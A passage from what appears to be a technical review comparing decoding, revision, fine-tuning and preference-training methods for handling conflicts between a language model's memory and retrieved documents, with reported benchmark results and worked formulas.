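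Self-Disagreement kept far more right answers but also rejected many valid corrections. On Qwen3-8B, it gained 36.0 points on keeping right answers and lost 25.7 on accepting valid corrections, so it improves overall accuracy only if the model's first answer is right in at least 42% of these disputes. For Gemma, the threshold is 32%. A RAG system with good documents and a model that recalls facts poorly could easily fall below both.

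Abbasloo and Cheng also tested the models on nine public benchmarks, having each model argue against its own answer. The original Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 53.3% on its first answers to 50.0% on its final ones, and the SCoRe version's fell from 55.3% to 53.2%. With Self-Disagreement, accuracy went from 55.6% to 55.9%. The training kept the argument from lowering accuracy, but the argument barely improved on the first answers.

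Training a model to resist challenges in general may be easier than training it to tell right challenges from wrong ones. Abbasloo and Cheng tested a Llama 3.1 8B model that other researchers had trained on trivia questions to resist wrong persuasion and accept right persuasion. It kept right answers more often than the original Llama (38.7% against 23.6%) but accepted right challenges less often (69.5% against 84.2%), so the average of the two rates hardly changed. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the test used reasoning problems instead of trivia.

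### Moving revision into the first answer

Even a model that has been trained well to revise must write a draft and then a second answer. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a model to revise and then teaching it to produce the improved answer directly.

In the first phase, the model attempted problems with known final answers. After each attempt, the system inserted a statement that the response was incorrect and the model should start over, or a request to rephrase the solution if it was right. The researchers kept revisions that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 of them.

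The second phase uses a frozen copy of this model as the reviser. The model being trained writes a solution from the problem alone. The reviser reads the problem, the solution and a mark saying whether the solution is right or wrong, then produces its own probability distribution for each token of the solution. Training moves the distributions of the model being trained towards the reviser's (distillation), so that model gets guidance on every token instead of a single mark for the whole solution.

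Qwen3-4B's average score on eight mathematics and programming tests rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after it learned to revise, and to 60.3% after distillation. Olmo 3 7B's average rose from 41.1% to 50.3% and then 51.5%. With standard reinforcement learning on the same questions, the models reached only 53.1% and 44.8%, respectively. After learning to revise, the models wrote very long solutions full of explicit revisions, and distillation cut their length by about half. The distilled model answers once, without a separate revision for each query.

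The method requires a reliable way to judge whether the model's answers are correct during training. In a separate test, He and colleagues told Qwen3-4B whether its first attempt was right and asked it to revise. Revision raised accuracy by 1.1 points before training and by 5.0 points after the first training phase. A deployed model would not be told whether its first attempt was right, but the main results do not depend on this information because they measure answers written from the problem alone.

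### From solved problems to remembered facts

The results for SCoRe and Self-Distillation Zero come from mathematics and code. Revise-RL's data included some science and general-knowledge questions, but its training did not involve conflicts between the model's memory and a document. The gains would carry over to factual conflicts only if several conditions held.

A model can learn to revise a wrong answer only if it can obtain the correct one. It can divide 192 by 7 again, but it cannot work out who took over Amazon Web Services in June 2024. If the name is not in its weights, it needs a source, both in training and in use. Trainers also need reliable labels, and labels for facts go out of date. Rewarding "Jassy" as the answer to who runs Amazon Web Services was correct in 2020 but would now teach the model an error.

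Some training passages must be false. If every passage is true, a model can earn full reward by always copying the passage, without judging whether it is true.

Distillation raises a further difficulty. If only the reviser is given a passage, training the model to match the reviser would tend to store the fact in the model's weights, where it can go out of date. If the model is given the passage too, it might instead learn how to use passages. Only this second approach would help with new conflicts, but He and colleagues' experiments do not test it.

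### Training a model to follow the passage

Other researchers train the decision between memory and passage directly, so that the first answer is already the intended one. An early example is knowledge-aware fine-tuning, which Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, applied to the T5 and PaLM models. It ranks the sources in a fixed order: a relevant passage comes first, then memory, then an irrelevant passage. A passage counts as relevant if it logically implies an answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. The training targets follow from this order:

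| Passage in the training example | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Relevant and unaltered | The right answer |
| Relevant, with the answer replaced by a false one | The false answer |
| Irrelevant or missing | The model's own closed-book answer, even if wrong |

The last row does not use the right answer, even though trainers usually know it, because a model that must produce an answer missing from both its passage and its memory learns that passages can be ignored. Li and colleagues found this effect even without altered passages in the training data. They tested their models on questions that all of them could answer from memory, but replaced the answer in the passage. The largest T5 model gave the replacement 37% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and 69% of the time after training on data with most of the mismatched passages removed.

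After training with the full method, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model followed altered passages 24 times as often as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and it was six times as good at not taking answers from irrelevant passages. The models did not noticeably memorize the false answers they were trained on. The largest T5 model's closed-book answers matched those false answers 6.6% of the time before training and 6.8% after.

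The trained model does worse than the original when the passage is wrong. Both were asked which band Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to and given a passage altered to say the Rolling Stones. The original model still answered Pink Floyd, but the trained model answered the Rolling Stones.

### Preferring the faithful answer

Knowledge-aware fine-tuning shows the model only the answer it should give, but in *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) also show it the answer to avoid. They took facts from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write accurate passages around them, and then replaced key names in those passages with false ones. One altered passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American citizen and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. The accompanying question is about the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred response uses the passage to reach Komšić,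 while the rejected one uses real facts to reach Charles III.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of its original version. For a prompt x, a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w|x) / p₀(w|x)) − log(p(l|x) / p₀(l|x))])

Here p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the original. σ is the same function as in CoCoA's formula, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the Komšić response and halves that of the Charles III response. With β = 1, the bracketed term is log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. Like CAD's formula, the loss does not measure whether either response is true.

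For questions about a single altered fact, the table shows the percentage of responses that gave the passage's false answer and the percentage that gave the true one.

| Model | Passage's answer: before | after | True answer: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 92.3 | 25.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 69.7 | 44.3 | 12.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 78.6 | 40.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 74.3 | 43.3 | 11.6 |

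Bi and colleagues count the fall in true answers as a success, which is reasonable if the user wants to know what the document contains. But Llama 3 8B lost more than two thirds of the factually correct answers it had given despite the false passages.

Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to check whether the training had damaged the models, and found only small changes. But those questions came without a passage, so the result suggests that the models kept their knowledge without showing whether they would still use it when a document was false. Bi and colleagues recommend this training as a standard step for language models. Their evidence supports it for systems that must follow trusted documents, and they acknowledge that they have not tested it extensively in ordinary RAG.

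Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the rate of faithful answers by less than two points on every model in the table. Bi and colleagues conclude that training also needs a rejected response for comparison. That is doubtful as a general rule, because Longpre's and Li's groups had earlier succeeded with plain fine-tuning. The small gain here may reflect this particular training setup.

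Preference training of this kind is still in use. GuarantRAG, a newer system, is also trained to prefer answers grounded in documents, according to the survey *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

### Teaching a model when to distrust the passage

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues at Duke University (2024) set a harder goal called situated faithfulness, meaning that the model gives the right answer whether the passage is right or wrong. They test every question twice, with a true passage and with a false one, and average the two accuracies.

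A false passage cannot help a model with a question it could not answer anyway, so accuracy on false passages cannot exceed closed-book accuracy. A model that knows 60% of the answers can therefore average at most (100 + 60) / 2 = 80%, even if it gets every question with a true passage right. GPT-4o generated most of the false passages, but the researchers also collected Reddit posts containing people's real factual mistakes.

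CR-DPO trains on the same kind of preference pairs as Context-DPO, but the preferred source varies by question. If the model's closed-book answer is wrong, the researchers give it a true passage, tell it the passage is right, and have it explain why. This explanation becomes the preferred response. They then tell the model the passage is wrong, and its explanation of why becomes the rejected response. If the closed-book answer is right, the preferred explanation defends it. The model thus trains on its own explanations of why to trust a correct passage and why to distrust an incorrect one.

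CR-DPO improved Llama 3 8B by 8.9% on average, including on datasets it had not seen in training. Larger models gained more from prompts alone. Warning GPT-4o that the passage might be wrong and telling it to weigh the passage against its own knowledge raised its score by up to 24.2% over simply answering with the passage.

The score weights true and false passages equally, which favors methods that train a model to distrust passages. In most deployed systems, false passages should be much rarer than true ones, so a small loss of accuracy on true passages could cancel a large gain on false ones. A developer should therefore look at the two accuracies separately. Like the decoding methods, CR-DPO cannot help when the model's memory and the passage are both wrong.

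### What reinforcement learning can teach

Reinforcement learning could either strengthen a model's existing habits or teach it to abandon them when the evidence changes. This is hard to test in an ordinary language model because nobody knows exactly how strong its prior beliefs are. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small models from scratch on 9 million simple puzzle games, so that they could set those beliefs themselves.

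In a typical game, the player has to open a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a share v of games, the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key looks the same in both cases. After k failures, the probability that the rule has changed is

P(changed) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

With v = 5%, P(changed) is 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two. If only one try is left, the hammer wins with probability P(changed) and the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − P(changed)), so the hammer is the better choice once P(changed) exceeds 44%. An ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

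The training games came from a scripted player that switched with exactly these probabilities. The researchers then measured the probability that a model gave to the hammer, as a share of the total for both tools, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Situation | Ideal belief that the rule changed | Model before | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, v = 5% | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Two failures, v = 5% | 57% | 56% | 77% |

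Before reinforcement learning, the model hedged like the player in its training games. Afterwards it acted more decisively, switching less often after one failure, which was too little evidence to justify a switch, and more often after two, which was enough.

Training taught the model to switch only if it already switched successfully now and then. The algorithm, GRPO, makes a group of attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that group. When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures in the training games, the model learned it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, the model learned it in none of 90 runs and became even less likely to switch.

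Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict whether a run would learn to switch from the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning, and about 80 gave it a 90% chance. More training could therefore make a rare behavior learnable. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that occurred only 1 in 232 times and that earlier runs had failed to learn. Most runs learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none, so a single failed run is weak evidence that the training cannot work.

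For knowledge conflicts, this suggests measuring how often a model makes the desired choice before training. Models often accept a passage that contradicts them, so reinforcement learning would have many successes to build on. They resist a false passage much less often. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, four small models did so on only 1% to 5% of questions with ordinary decoding.

If each attempt at resisting has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 8% of the time, so getting 35 successful groups would take about 450 groups. At a 0.01% chance, it would take about 44,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle world, whose largest model had 85 million parameters. Still, they suggest first giving worked examples of justified distrust, as CR-DPO does, to a model that almost never resists on its own.

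### Editing the fact, or editing the output

Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in the model's weights. An editing method takes a question and its new answer, then adjusts the weights until the model gives that answer. Someone must therefore already know the correct answer, for example that Matt Garman now runs Amazon Web Services. Editing is useful for known corrections that many users will need, but it cannot settle a conflict that first appears when a search returns an unexpected passage. Li and colleagues also warn that changing one fact in the weights can disturb unrelated ones.

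Developers who use a model through a service that returns only text can't edit its weights. *Assessing and Post-Processing Black Box Large Language Models for Knowledge Editing*, which first appeared as *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models* (2024), describes postEdit, a method that edits the model's answers instead. The developer keeps a list of corrected facts outside the model. After the model answers, a search component looks for a relevant entry, and a second model, the post-editor, checks whether the entry applies and changes the answer if it does.

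When a user asks who runs Amazon Web Services, the post-editor should replace Jassy with Garman and keep the rest of the wording. When a user asks who ran it in 2018, the post-editor should leave Jassy in place, even if the search returns the same entry. The post-editor learns to apply corrections but does not store them, so the developer can add a fact to the list without retraining the post-editor. The list also stays on the developer's side, which protects private information.

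Despite its name, postEdit is closer to the revision-based methods than to weight editing. Like them, it checks a finished draft against evidence and rewrites what conflicts, but its evidence comes from a list of approved corrections instead of a web search. This removes much of the risk of finding a bad source, but the system can correct only the facts on the list.

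## Is it better to correct every token or only the answers that fail a check?

A system can combine contrastive decoding with revision by writing an ordinary answer, checking it against the passage, and using contrast only if the answer fails the check. Lee and colleagues built such a system, called Accept-or-Repair (AoR), and compared it with decoders that apply contrast to every answer.

### How Accept-or-Repair works

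AoR needs no training and takes up to five steps:

1. The model answers the question by ordinary sampling, with the passage in the prompt.
2. A program looks for the answer in the passage, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. If it finds the answer, the system returns it unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the model also answers closed-book, which gives a sample of its memory.
4. The model writes a replacement with CAD. If the replacement fails the same check, the model writes another with Instructive Decoding, a form of contrastive decoding whose second prompt keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it. The system returns the first replacement that passes.
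5. If neither passes, the system returns the first replacement that does not merely repeat the closed-book answer. If there is none, it returns the original answer.

The first answer to the Ireland question, 1922, did not appear in the altered passage. CAD then produced 1971, which did. Another altered passage named Neal Dahlen as the voice of Hiccup in an animated film. Llama 3.1 8B answered Jay Baruchel, the real actor, and CAD gave the same answer, but Instructive Decoding gave Neal Dahlen.

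The check can preserve a correct answer that CAD would change. In one case with an unaltered passage, the question was how many games in a row the University of Connecticut women's basketball team had won, and Qwen3-8B correctly answered 111. CAD changed the answer to "two", apparently because the passage mentions the team's two longest winning streaks. AoR accepted 111 and never ran CAD. The word "two" is also in the passage and would have passed the check, so AoR got this question right because it checks the ordinary answer first.

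The closed-book answer matters most in multiple-choice questions, where the program scores each option by how much of its wording occurs in the passage. If another option scores higher than the closed-book answer, a memory veto blocks that answer's letter during repair. For a question about what would most likely form a fossil, the passage had been written to favor "a mineral". Qwen3-14B chose "a bone" with and without the passage, and CAD also chose it. Once the veto blocked the letter for "a bone", CAD chose "a mineral".

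### Results against eight baselines

The main test used instruction-tuned versions of six models: four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Two of the five tasks, NQ-Swap and FaithEval (multiple-choice questions), used counterfactual passages and counted the passage's false answer as correct. The other three used ordinary passages and were HotpotQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) and NQ-Swap with its unedited passages. FaithEval scores are percentages of correct answers, and the others are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the reference.

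The strict-prompt baseline adds an instruction to use only the passage, even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. The random-passage decoding baseline contrasts the passage with one from another question. The last column shows the total tokens processed, including prompts, relative to ordinary sampling.

| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
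| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| CAD | 68.1 (+7.8) | 72.6 (−2.1) | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 (+3.2) | 74.8 (+0.1) | 1.18 |
| COIECD | 68.0 (+7.7) | 72.8 (−1.9) | 1.18 |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 (+0.3) | 74.8 (+0.1) | 1.18 |
| Random-passage decoding | 66.1 (+5.8) | 74.4 (−0.3) | 2.00 |
| Instructive Decoding | 66.0 (+5.8) | 74.7 (0.0) | 2.01 |
| Strict prompt | 62.5 (+2.2) | 74.6 (0.0) | 1.03 |
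| Strict prompt with CAD | 69.9 (+9.6) | 71.1 (−3.6) | 1.21 |
| AoR | 72.8 (+12.5) | 77.0 (+2.3) | 1.71 |

AoR was the only method that clearly improved both averages. Using CAD on every answer adds an average of 7.8 points on questions whose passage contradicts the model and loses an average of 2.1 on the rest, so it raises the overall score only if more than about 21% of the questions have a contradicting passage.

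No-Worse CAD, the token-level gate by Tao and Agrawal, avoided CAD's losses but missed most of its gains. When Lee and colleagues traced it on Qwen3-8B, it used contrast for at most 0.5% of tokens on any task. The gate depends on the model's confidence, and a model can be confident about an answer that the passage contradicts. In the earlier Ireland illustration, 1922 leads 1971 by 0.10 with the passage in the prompt. The gate requires a lead of only 0.05, so it would leave 1922 in place.

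AoR has an advantage over a decoder that answers once, because it can try again. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) argues that such comparisons should give each method the same budget of tokens or time. AoR processes more tokens than CAD, but extra attempts alone do not explain its lead. A majority vote over three ordinary answers used three times the computation of a single answer and scored about the same on both kinds of passage.

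### Why contrast helps some answers and hurts others

Let S be the event that the ordinary answer passes the check. A decoder's average gain over ordinary sampling is then the sum of its gains in two groups, each weighted by its share of the answers:

average gain = P(S) × (gain when supported) + P(not S) × (gain when unsupported)

On ordinary passages, 83.6% of the answers passed the check. CAD lowered their scores by 4.1 points on average, which changes the overall score by 0.836 × (−4.1) = −3.4 points. It raised the scores of the remaining 16.4% by about 8 points, which adds 1.3 points overall. Together, these changes produce the 2.1-point loss in the table. A system that keeps every supported answer avoids the 3.4-point loss, so CAD should then gain 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues measured this gain when they let CAD replace only the unsupported answers.

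On counterfactual passages, the two terms for CAD are −0.2 and +8.0, so the check can prevent little loss there. Using the check to limit correction to unsupported answers raised the average over the two kinds of passage by 0.1 to 2.7 points for all eight baselines. The check also made stronger contrast usable. With it, CAD, Instructive Decoding and random-passage decoding each reached their best average at the strongest of four settings, although without it all three fell below ordinary sampling on ordinary passages at that setting.

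CAD changed 18.5% of the supported answers on ordinary passages, and 41% of those changes produced an answer that was not in the passage. CAD made 12.2% of the correct answers wrong, while sampling again made 2.7% wrong, so random variation accounts for little of the damage.

Part of the cause is that CAD penalizes answers the model would give without the passage, even when the passage supports them. The average loss was 7.4 points for supported answers that the model would give at least half the time without the passage, and 3.0 points for those it would give less than 1% of the time. But the second group is so much larger that it accounts for about half of the total loss, so this penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

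Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with their conflict classifier on Llama 2 7B. Using contrast only on predicted conflicts, instead of on every item, raised accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3% on items without a conflict and from 73.9% to 74.8% on items with one. But unselective contrast is not always harmful. On the same model, plain CAD raised accuracy on items without a conflict from 78.1% to 82.0%.

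### What the check adds and what contrast adds

Several variants of AoR separate the two parts. The table leaves out FaithEval because the memory veto has a large effect on multiple-choice questions and almost none on the other tasks.

| Method | NQ-Swap | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 56.9 | 74.7 |
| CAD on every answer | 62.4 | 72.6 |
| Check, then CAD | 62.8 | 76.0 |
| Check, then ordinary resampling | 58.1 | 75.4 |
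| Check, then resampling with the strict prompt | 61.2 | 75.8 |
| AoR (check, then CAD and Instructive Decoding) | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| AoR without accepting the first answer | 66.6 | 75.7 |

On NQ-Swap, most of the gain comes from contrast. Adding the check to CAD raises the score by only 0.4 points, while replacing AoR's contrastive repairs with ordinary resampling removes 7.1 points of its 8.3-point gain. On ordinary passages, the check makes the larger difference. Adding it moves CAD from 2.1 points below ordinary sampling to 1.3 points above it. Contrast helps there only on answers that have failed the check.

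The FaithEval result has a different source and is weak evidence about whether checking answers helps. On most of its questions, the passage contains the exact text of no option or of several, so no answer can pass the check. Adding only the veto to ordinary sampling raised its score from 63.6% to 74.5%, and AoR reached 80.4%. Yet FaithEval has half the weight in the average gain of 12.5 points and accounts for more than half of that gain. Without FaithEval, AoR's lead over the best baseline shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.6.

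Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary revision. They showed the model its rejected answer, told it that the answer did not occur in the passage, and asked again. The model repeated 45% of the rejected answers, and only 15% of its new answers passed the check, compared with 33% of CAD's answers to the same questions. Revision gained 1.6 points on NQ-Swap and 0.2 on ordinary passages, while a single CAD repair used a similar number of tokens and gained 5.9 and 1.3 points. So for short answers taken from a model's memory, changing token probabilities worked better than pointing out the mistake. Jeripity Venkata's finding that models tend to keep an answer they have already stated may explain part of the difference.

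### Choosing which answers to repair

Word matching is a crude check, so Lee and colleagues compared it with more sophisticated ones. CAD replaced the answers each check selected, with no further test of the replacements. All the checks except the closed-book comparison selected the same number of answers. The table shows the gain over ordinary sampling.

| How the system selects answers for repair | NQ-Swap | Ordinary passages |
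|---|---|---|
| Answer does not occur in the passage | +5.9 | +1.3 |
| Model gives the answer a low probability | +4.2 | +0.2 |
| Passage adds little to the answer's probability | +4.8 | −0.8 |
| Model doubts that the passage supports the answer | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| Entailment model finds little support | +3.7 | −0.2 |
| Answer is the same as the closed-book answer | +1.5 | −0.8 |

The difference comes mainly from how well each check finds memorized answers. Word matching selected 99.5% of the NQ-Swap answers that repeated the original, unaltered fact. Answer probability, the model's own judgment and the entailment model each selected only 54% to 55%. A model that has just answered from memory often also judges that the passage supports its answer.

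These tasks suit word matching unusually well because the reference answers are nearly always phrases from the passage. Even without a check or contrast, a decoder that could only copy a phrase from the passage scored 61.4 on NQ-Swap and 76.3 on ordinary passages. That was more than half of AoR's gain on each, using the same number of tokens as ordinary sampling.

The scoring also favors answers that use the passage's wording. When any answer containing the reference answer counted as correct, AoR's gain on ordinary passages fell from 2.3 points to 0.6. When Qwen2.5 32B judged whether answers had the right meaning, the gain was 0.3 points, and the averages reported for a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, imply a loss of about 0.3. CAD lost 1.1, 3.8 and 2.7 points on the same three measures. There is therefore strong evidence that selective repair avoids CAD's damage, but weak evidence that it improves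 ordinary answers.

The judges also made mistakes. Qwen2.5 rejected 35% of the NQ-Swap answers that exactly matched the altered reference, while Gemma rejected 0.5%. Qwen2.5 was instructed to judge answers only against the references, but its own memorized knowledge probably interfered.

### Where selective repair reaches its limits

An answer can appear in the passage and still be wrong. On ordinary passages, about 15% of the answers that AoR accepted had an F1 score below 0.5. For the earlier question about Henry VIII's second wife, the check would have accepted Anne of Cleves, because the passage names her too.

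The check also uses the passage as the authority, so AoR, like CAD, would give 1971 even to a user who wants the historical date.

Word matching cannot handle long answers that paraphrase a source or combine several parts of it. For one-sentence answers, Lee and colleagues used a looser rule that ignores function words and words from the question, and requires every other word to appear in the passage. With this rule, AoR raised accuracy from 64.9% to 73.3% on NQ-Swap and from 88.6% to 89.3% on two ordinary tasks. Longer answers would need something like an entailment model or a prompted judge, which were worse than word matching at finding memorized answers. AoR still beat the closest baseline by 1.6 points when the model judged its own answers and by 2.0 points with the entailment model.

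The contrastive repairs need token probabilities, so a developer whose service returns only text could instead use the version of AoR that resamples with the strict prompt. That version kept about half of AoR's gain on both NQ-Swap and ordinary passages. AoR's lead does not seem to be limited to small models, since it beat the best baseline by 5.7 points on Qwen3-32B and by 4.8 on Llama 3.1 70B.

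### Combining a memory answer with a document answer

GuarantRAG, introduced in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), writes one complete answer from memory and another from the retrieved documents, then combines them while generating a final answer. The memory answer is meant to supply the structure, and the document answer is meant to supply the facts.

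A specially trained copy of the model writes the document answer. Its training uses DPO, with the document's content as the preferred response and the model's own memory answer as the rejected one, even when the memory answer is right. Another model splits the document answer into segments that each state one fact. As the system writes each token of the final answer, it finds the segment closest in meaning to the current sentence and adds that segment's numerical representation to the model's internal state:

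new state = old state + γ × segment

The setting γ controls the strength of the addition, and the model computes its token probabilities from the new state. GuarantRAG first decides whether a question needs documents, but unlike AoR, it does not check whether an answer needs correcting before it intervenes.

The alternative closest to ordinary revision puts both answers in a prompt and asks the model to combine their best aspects. With Qwen3-8B, this scored 67.6 on average over Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, compared with 71.7 for joint decoding. The scores average five measures of similarity to a reference, so the 4.1-point gap is not a difference in the percentage of questions answered correctly. Combining the answers through an attention mechanism scored 71.0. The paper's text reports a 2.7-point lead for joint decoding over that method, but the published scores differ by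 only 0.7.

Much of GuarantRAG's benefit comes from training. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-14B, standard RAG had an exact-match score of 34.5. Joint decoding alone raised it to 37.1, training alone to 38.2, and both together to 40.7. These tests did not separate questions with a knowledge conflict from the rest, so they do not show how often the method makes a correct answer wrong.

Choosing at random which half of the questions would use documents lowered the average only from 76.7 to 75.9, which is hard to explain. The 76.7 matches the main result for Qwen3-14B in thinking mode, which scored 59.5 without documents. If the random test used the same model, leaving half the questions without documents should have lowered the average by far more than 0.8 points. The advantage over prompting agrees with what Lee and colleagues found when they asked a model to reconsider, but it needs an independent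 test.

### One detector for both approaches

A fairer comparison would give decoding and revision the same information about what is wrong. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) comes close, although it studies image captions, where the conflict is between the text and a picture. Its detector estimates whether each object a caption mentions is in the image. It uses the model's attention and confidence, the position of the object's name in the caption, and how often the caption repeats that name.

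To correct during generation, the system writes five possible 20-token continuations, keeps the one with the best detector score, and repeats. To correct afterwards, it marks suspicious objects in a finished caption and has GPT-5 remove them. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the image.

| Model | Greedy, unedited | Greedy, then edited | Guided during generation |
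|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Editing did better on three models, and guided generation did better on two. Neither has a clear advantage, especially since editing relied on a much stronger outside model and the two methods started from different ways of generating text.

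However, editing depended more on the detector's quality. When Zohrabi and colleagues removed the information about position and repetition, the share of faulty LLaVA captions rose from 17.6% to 37.4% with editing, but only from 25.2% to 29.2% with guided generation. An editor that removes only marked objects leaves in every error the detector misses, whereas guided generation uses the detector only to rank five candidates, which may be easier.

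## What can each approach do when the sources are wrong or contradict each other?

A single false passage misleads most contrastive decoders and can make a reviser spoil a correct draft. When there are several passages, they can also contradict each other. In the earlier football example, one page lists Brazil first for World Cup titles and another lists Italy. An answer faithful to one page contradicts the other, so the system has to choose, search further or tell the user that the pages disagree.

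### Why CAD cannot choose between two passages

CAD compares the model's probabilities with all the passages in the prompt and with none of them. Suppose that the model finds the two football pages equally convincing, but that its memory slightly favours Brazil:

| | Brazil | Italy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passages, p_mem | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| With both passages, p_ctx | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
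| Result for α = 1, p_ctx² / p_mem | 0.675 | 2.025 | 0.017 |
| New probability, q | 0.25 | 0.75 | under 0.01 |

CAD gives Italy, the wrong answer, three times the probability of Brazil. Since p_ctx is the same for both countries, it cancels out, and the odds of Italy against Brazil are (0.30 / 0.10)^α. Italy comes out ahead only because the model assigns it a lower probability from memory. If Italy's probability from memory had been higher than Brazil's, CAD would have chosen Brazil.

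Interpolation leads to the opposite answer for an equally poor reason. In the common formula of Jiang and colleagues, τ = 0.5 favours Brazil by about 1.7 to one because the model's memory does. Changing τ adds no information about which page is newer or better sourced. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* about CAD, which treats all the passages as one block and so cannot shift weight from one to another.

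A decoder can compare passages if it also runs the model on each one separately. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first have the model judge whether each document alone contains enough information to answer the question. At each token, they add this score to a measure of how confidently the model predicts the next token from that document. They then take the documents with the highest and lowest totals and compute

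new logits = logits with all documents + ε × (logits with highest − logits with lowest)

where ε is the difference between the two totals.

One test of the new method used 568 questions about invented company facts, which no model could know from memory. Each question came with one correct document among false, outdated and irrelevant ones. With five documents, Qwen3.5 9B answered 17.8% of the questions correctly with ordinary decoding, 17.8% with CAD and 21.5% with the new method. With ten documents, the figures were 10.6%, 10.2% and 13.0%.

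Contrasting documents with each other helps a little where CAD does not, but about four in five answers are still wrong. One likely reason is that a false or outdated document also contains enough information to answer the question. Checking each document separately can't reveal that another has a later date.

### Which steps need a draft?

A system that works with whole claims has more options, but it can take most of them before it writes an answer.

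| Step | Before answering | What a complete draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the claims by source | Possible | Shows whether the answer mixes incompatible claims |
| Compare dates and credibility | Possible if the system keeps dates and publishers | Little |
| Search for more evidence | Possible once the system finds a disagreement | A specific claim to search for |
| Report the disagreement | Possible through an instruction | A check that the answer gives both sides |
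| Abstain | Possible if no source is good enough | The option of withholding one claim and keeping the rest |

In the football example, a program could list "Brazil, five titles" and "Italy, four titles", with the date of each page, before the model writes anything. But the model might mix the two into "Italy, with five titles", and a program can only check for that error after the draft is written.

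Keeping the candidates apart also makes it harder for the model to choose one without reporting the conflict. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) tests this with 300 examples built from Chinese and English sources, which may support different dates for the same event. The system should keep every answer that has evidence and report the conflict. Filtering out passages too early can hide the conflict instead. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports that Self-RAG, in which a model critiques and filters what it retrieves, scored 47.8% on a set of conflicting evidence, compared with 49.2% for standard RAG. The paper suggests that the filter removed too much contradictory evidence, although the 1.4-point gap could be chance.

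Models do not reliably compare the credibility of sources on their own. Earlier research cited in *SealQA* (2025) found that they gave more weight to a passage's apparent relevance than to signs of credibility, such as scientific references. *WikiContradict* (2024) tested models on 253 real contradictions that Wikipedia editors had identified, and the models of that time often failed to recognise or handle them.

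### Training a model to judge two sides

*Disentangling Reasoning Logic to Resolve Explicit Knowledge Conflicts* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents Knowledge Conflict Reasoning (KCR), which trains a model to decide between two conflicting passages. The prompt contains a question, two candidate answers, a passage supporting each, and a statement that only one answer is correct. For example, one passage might call Pluto a planet and the other a dwarf planet. The model reasons about both sides before writing its first answer, so KCR is not a post-generation editor.

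To prepare the training data, another model turns each passage into short chains of linked facts, either as text or as paths through a small graph. The model in training then makes several attempts at each question. Reinforcement learning rewards an attempt for three things:

- **Correctness:** the final answer is right.
- **Coherence:** the reasoning is closer to the correct side's chains than to the wrong side's, measured by how far the meaning shifts from step to step.
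- **Consistency:** the reasoning and the answer both resemble the same side, even if it is the wrong one.

Suppose the shifts add up to 0.30 for the correct side, 0.50 for the wrong side and 0.36 for the model's own reasoning. The model gets the coherence reward because 0.36 is closer to 0.30 than to 0.50. The reward depends on the size of the shifts, not the content of the reasoning, so an unsound argument could get it too.

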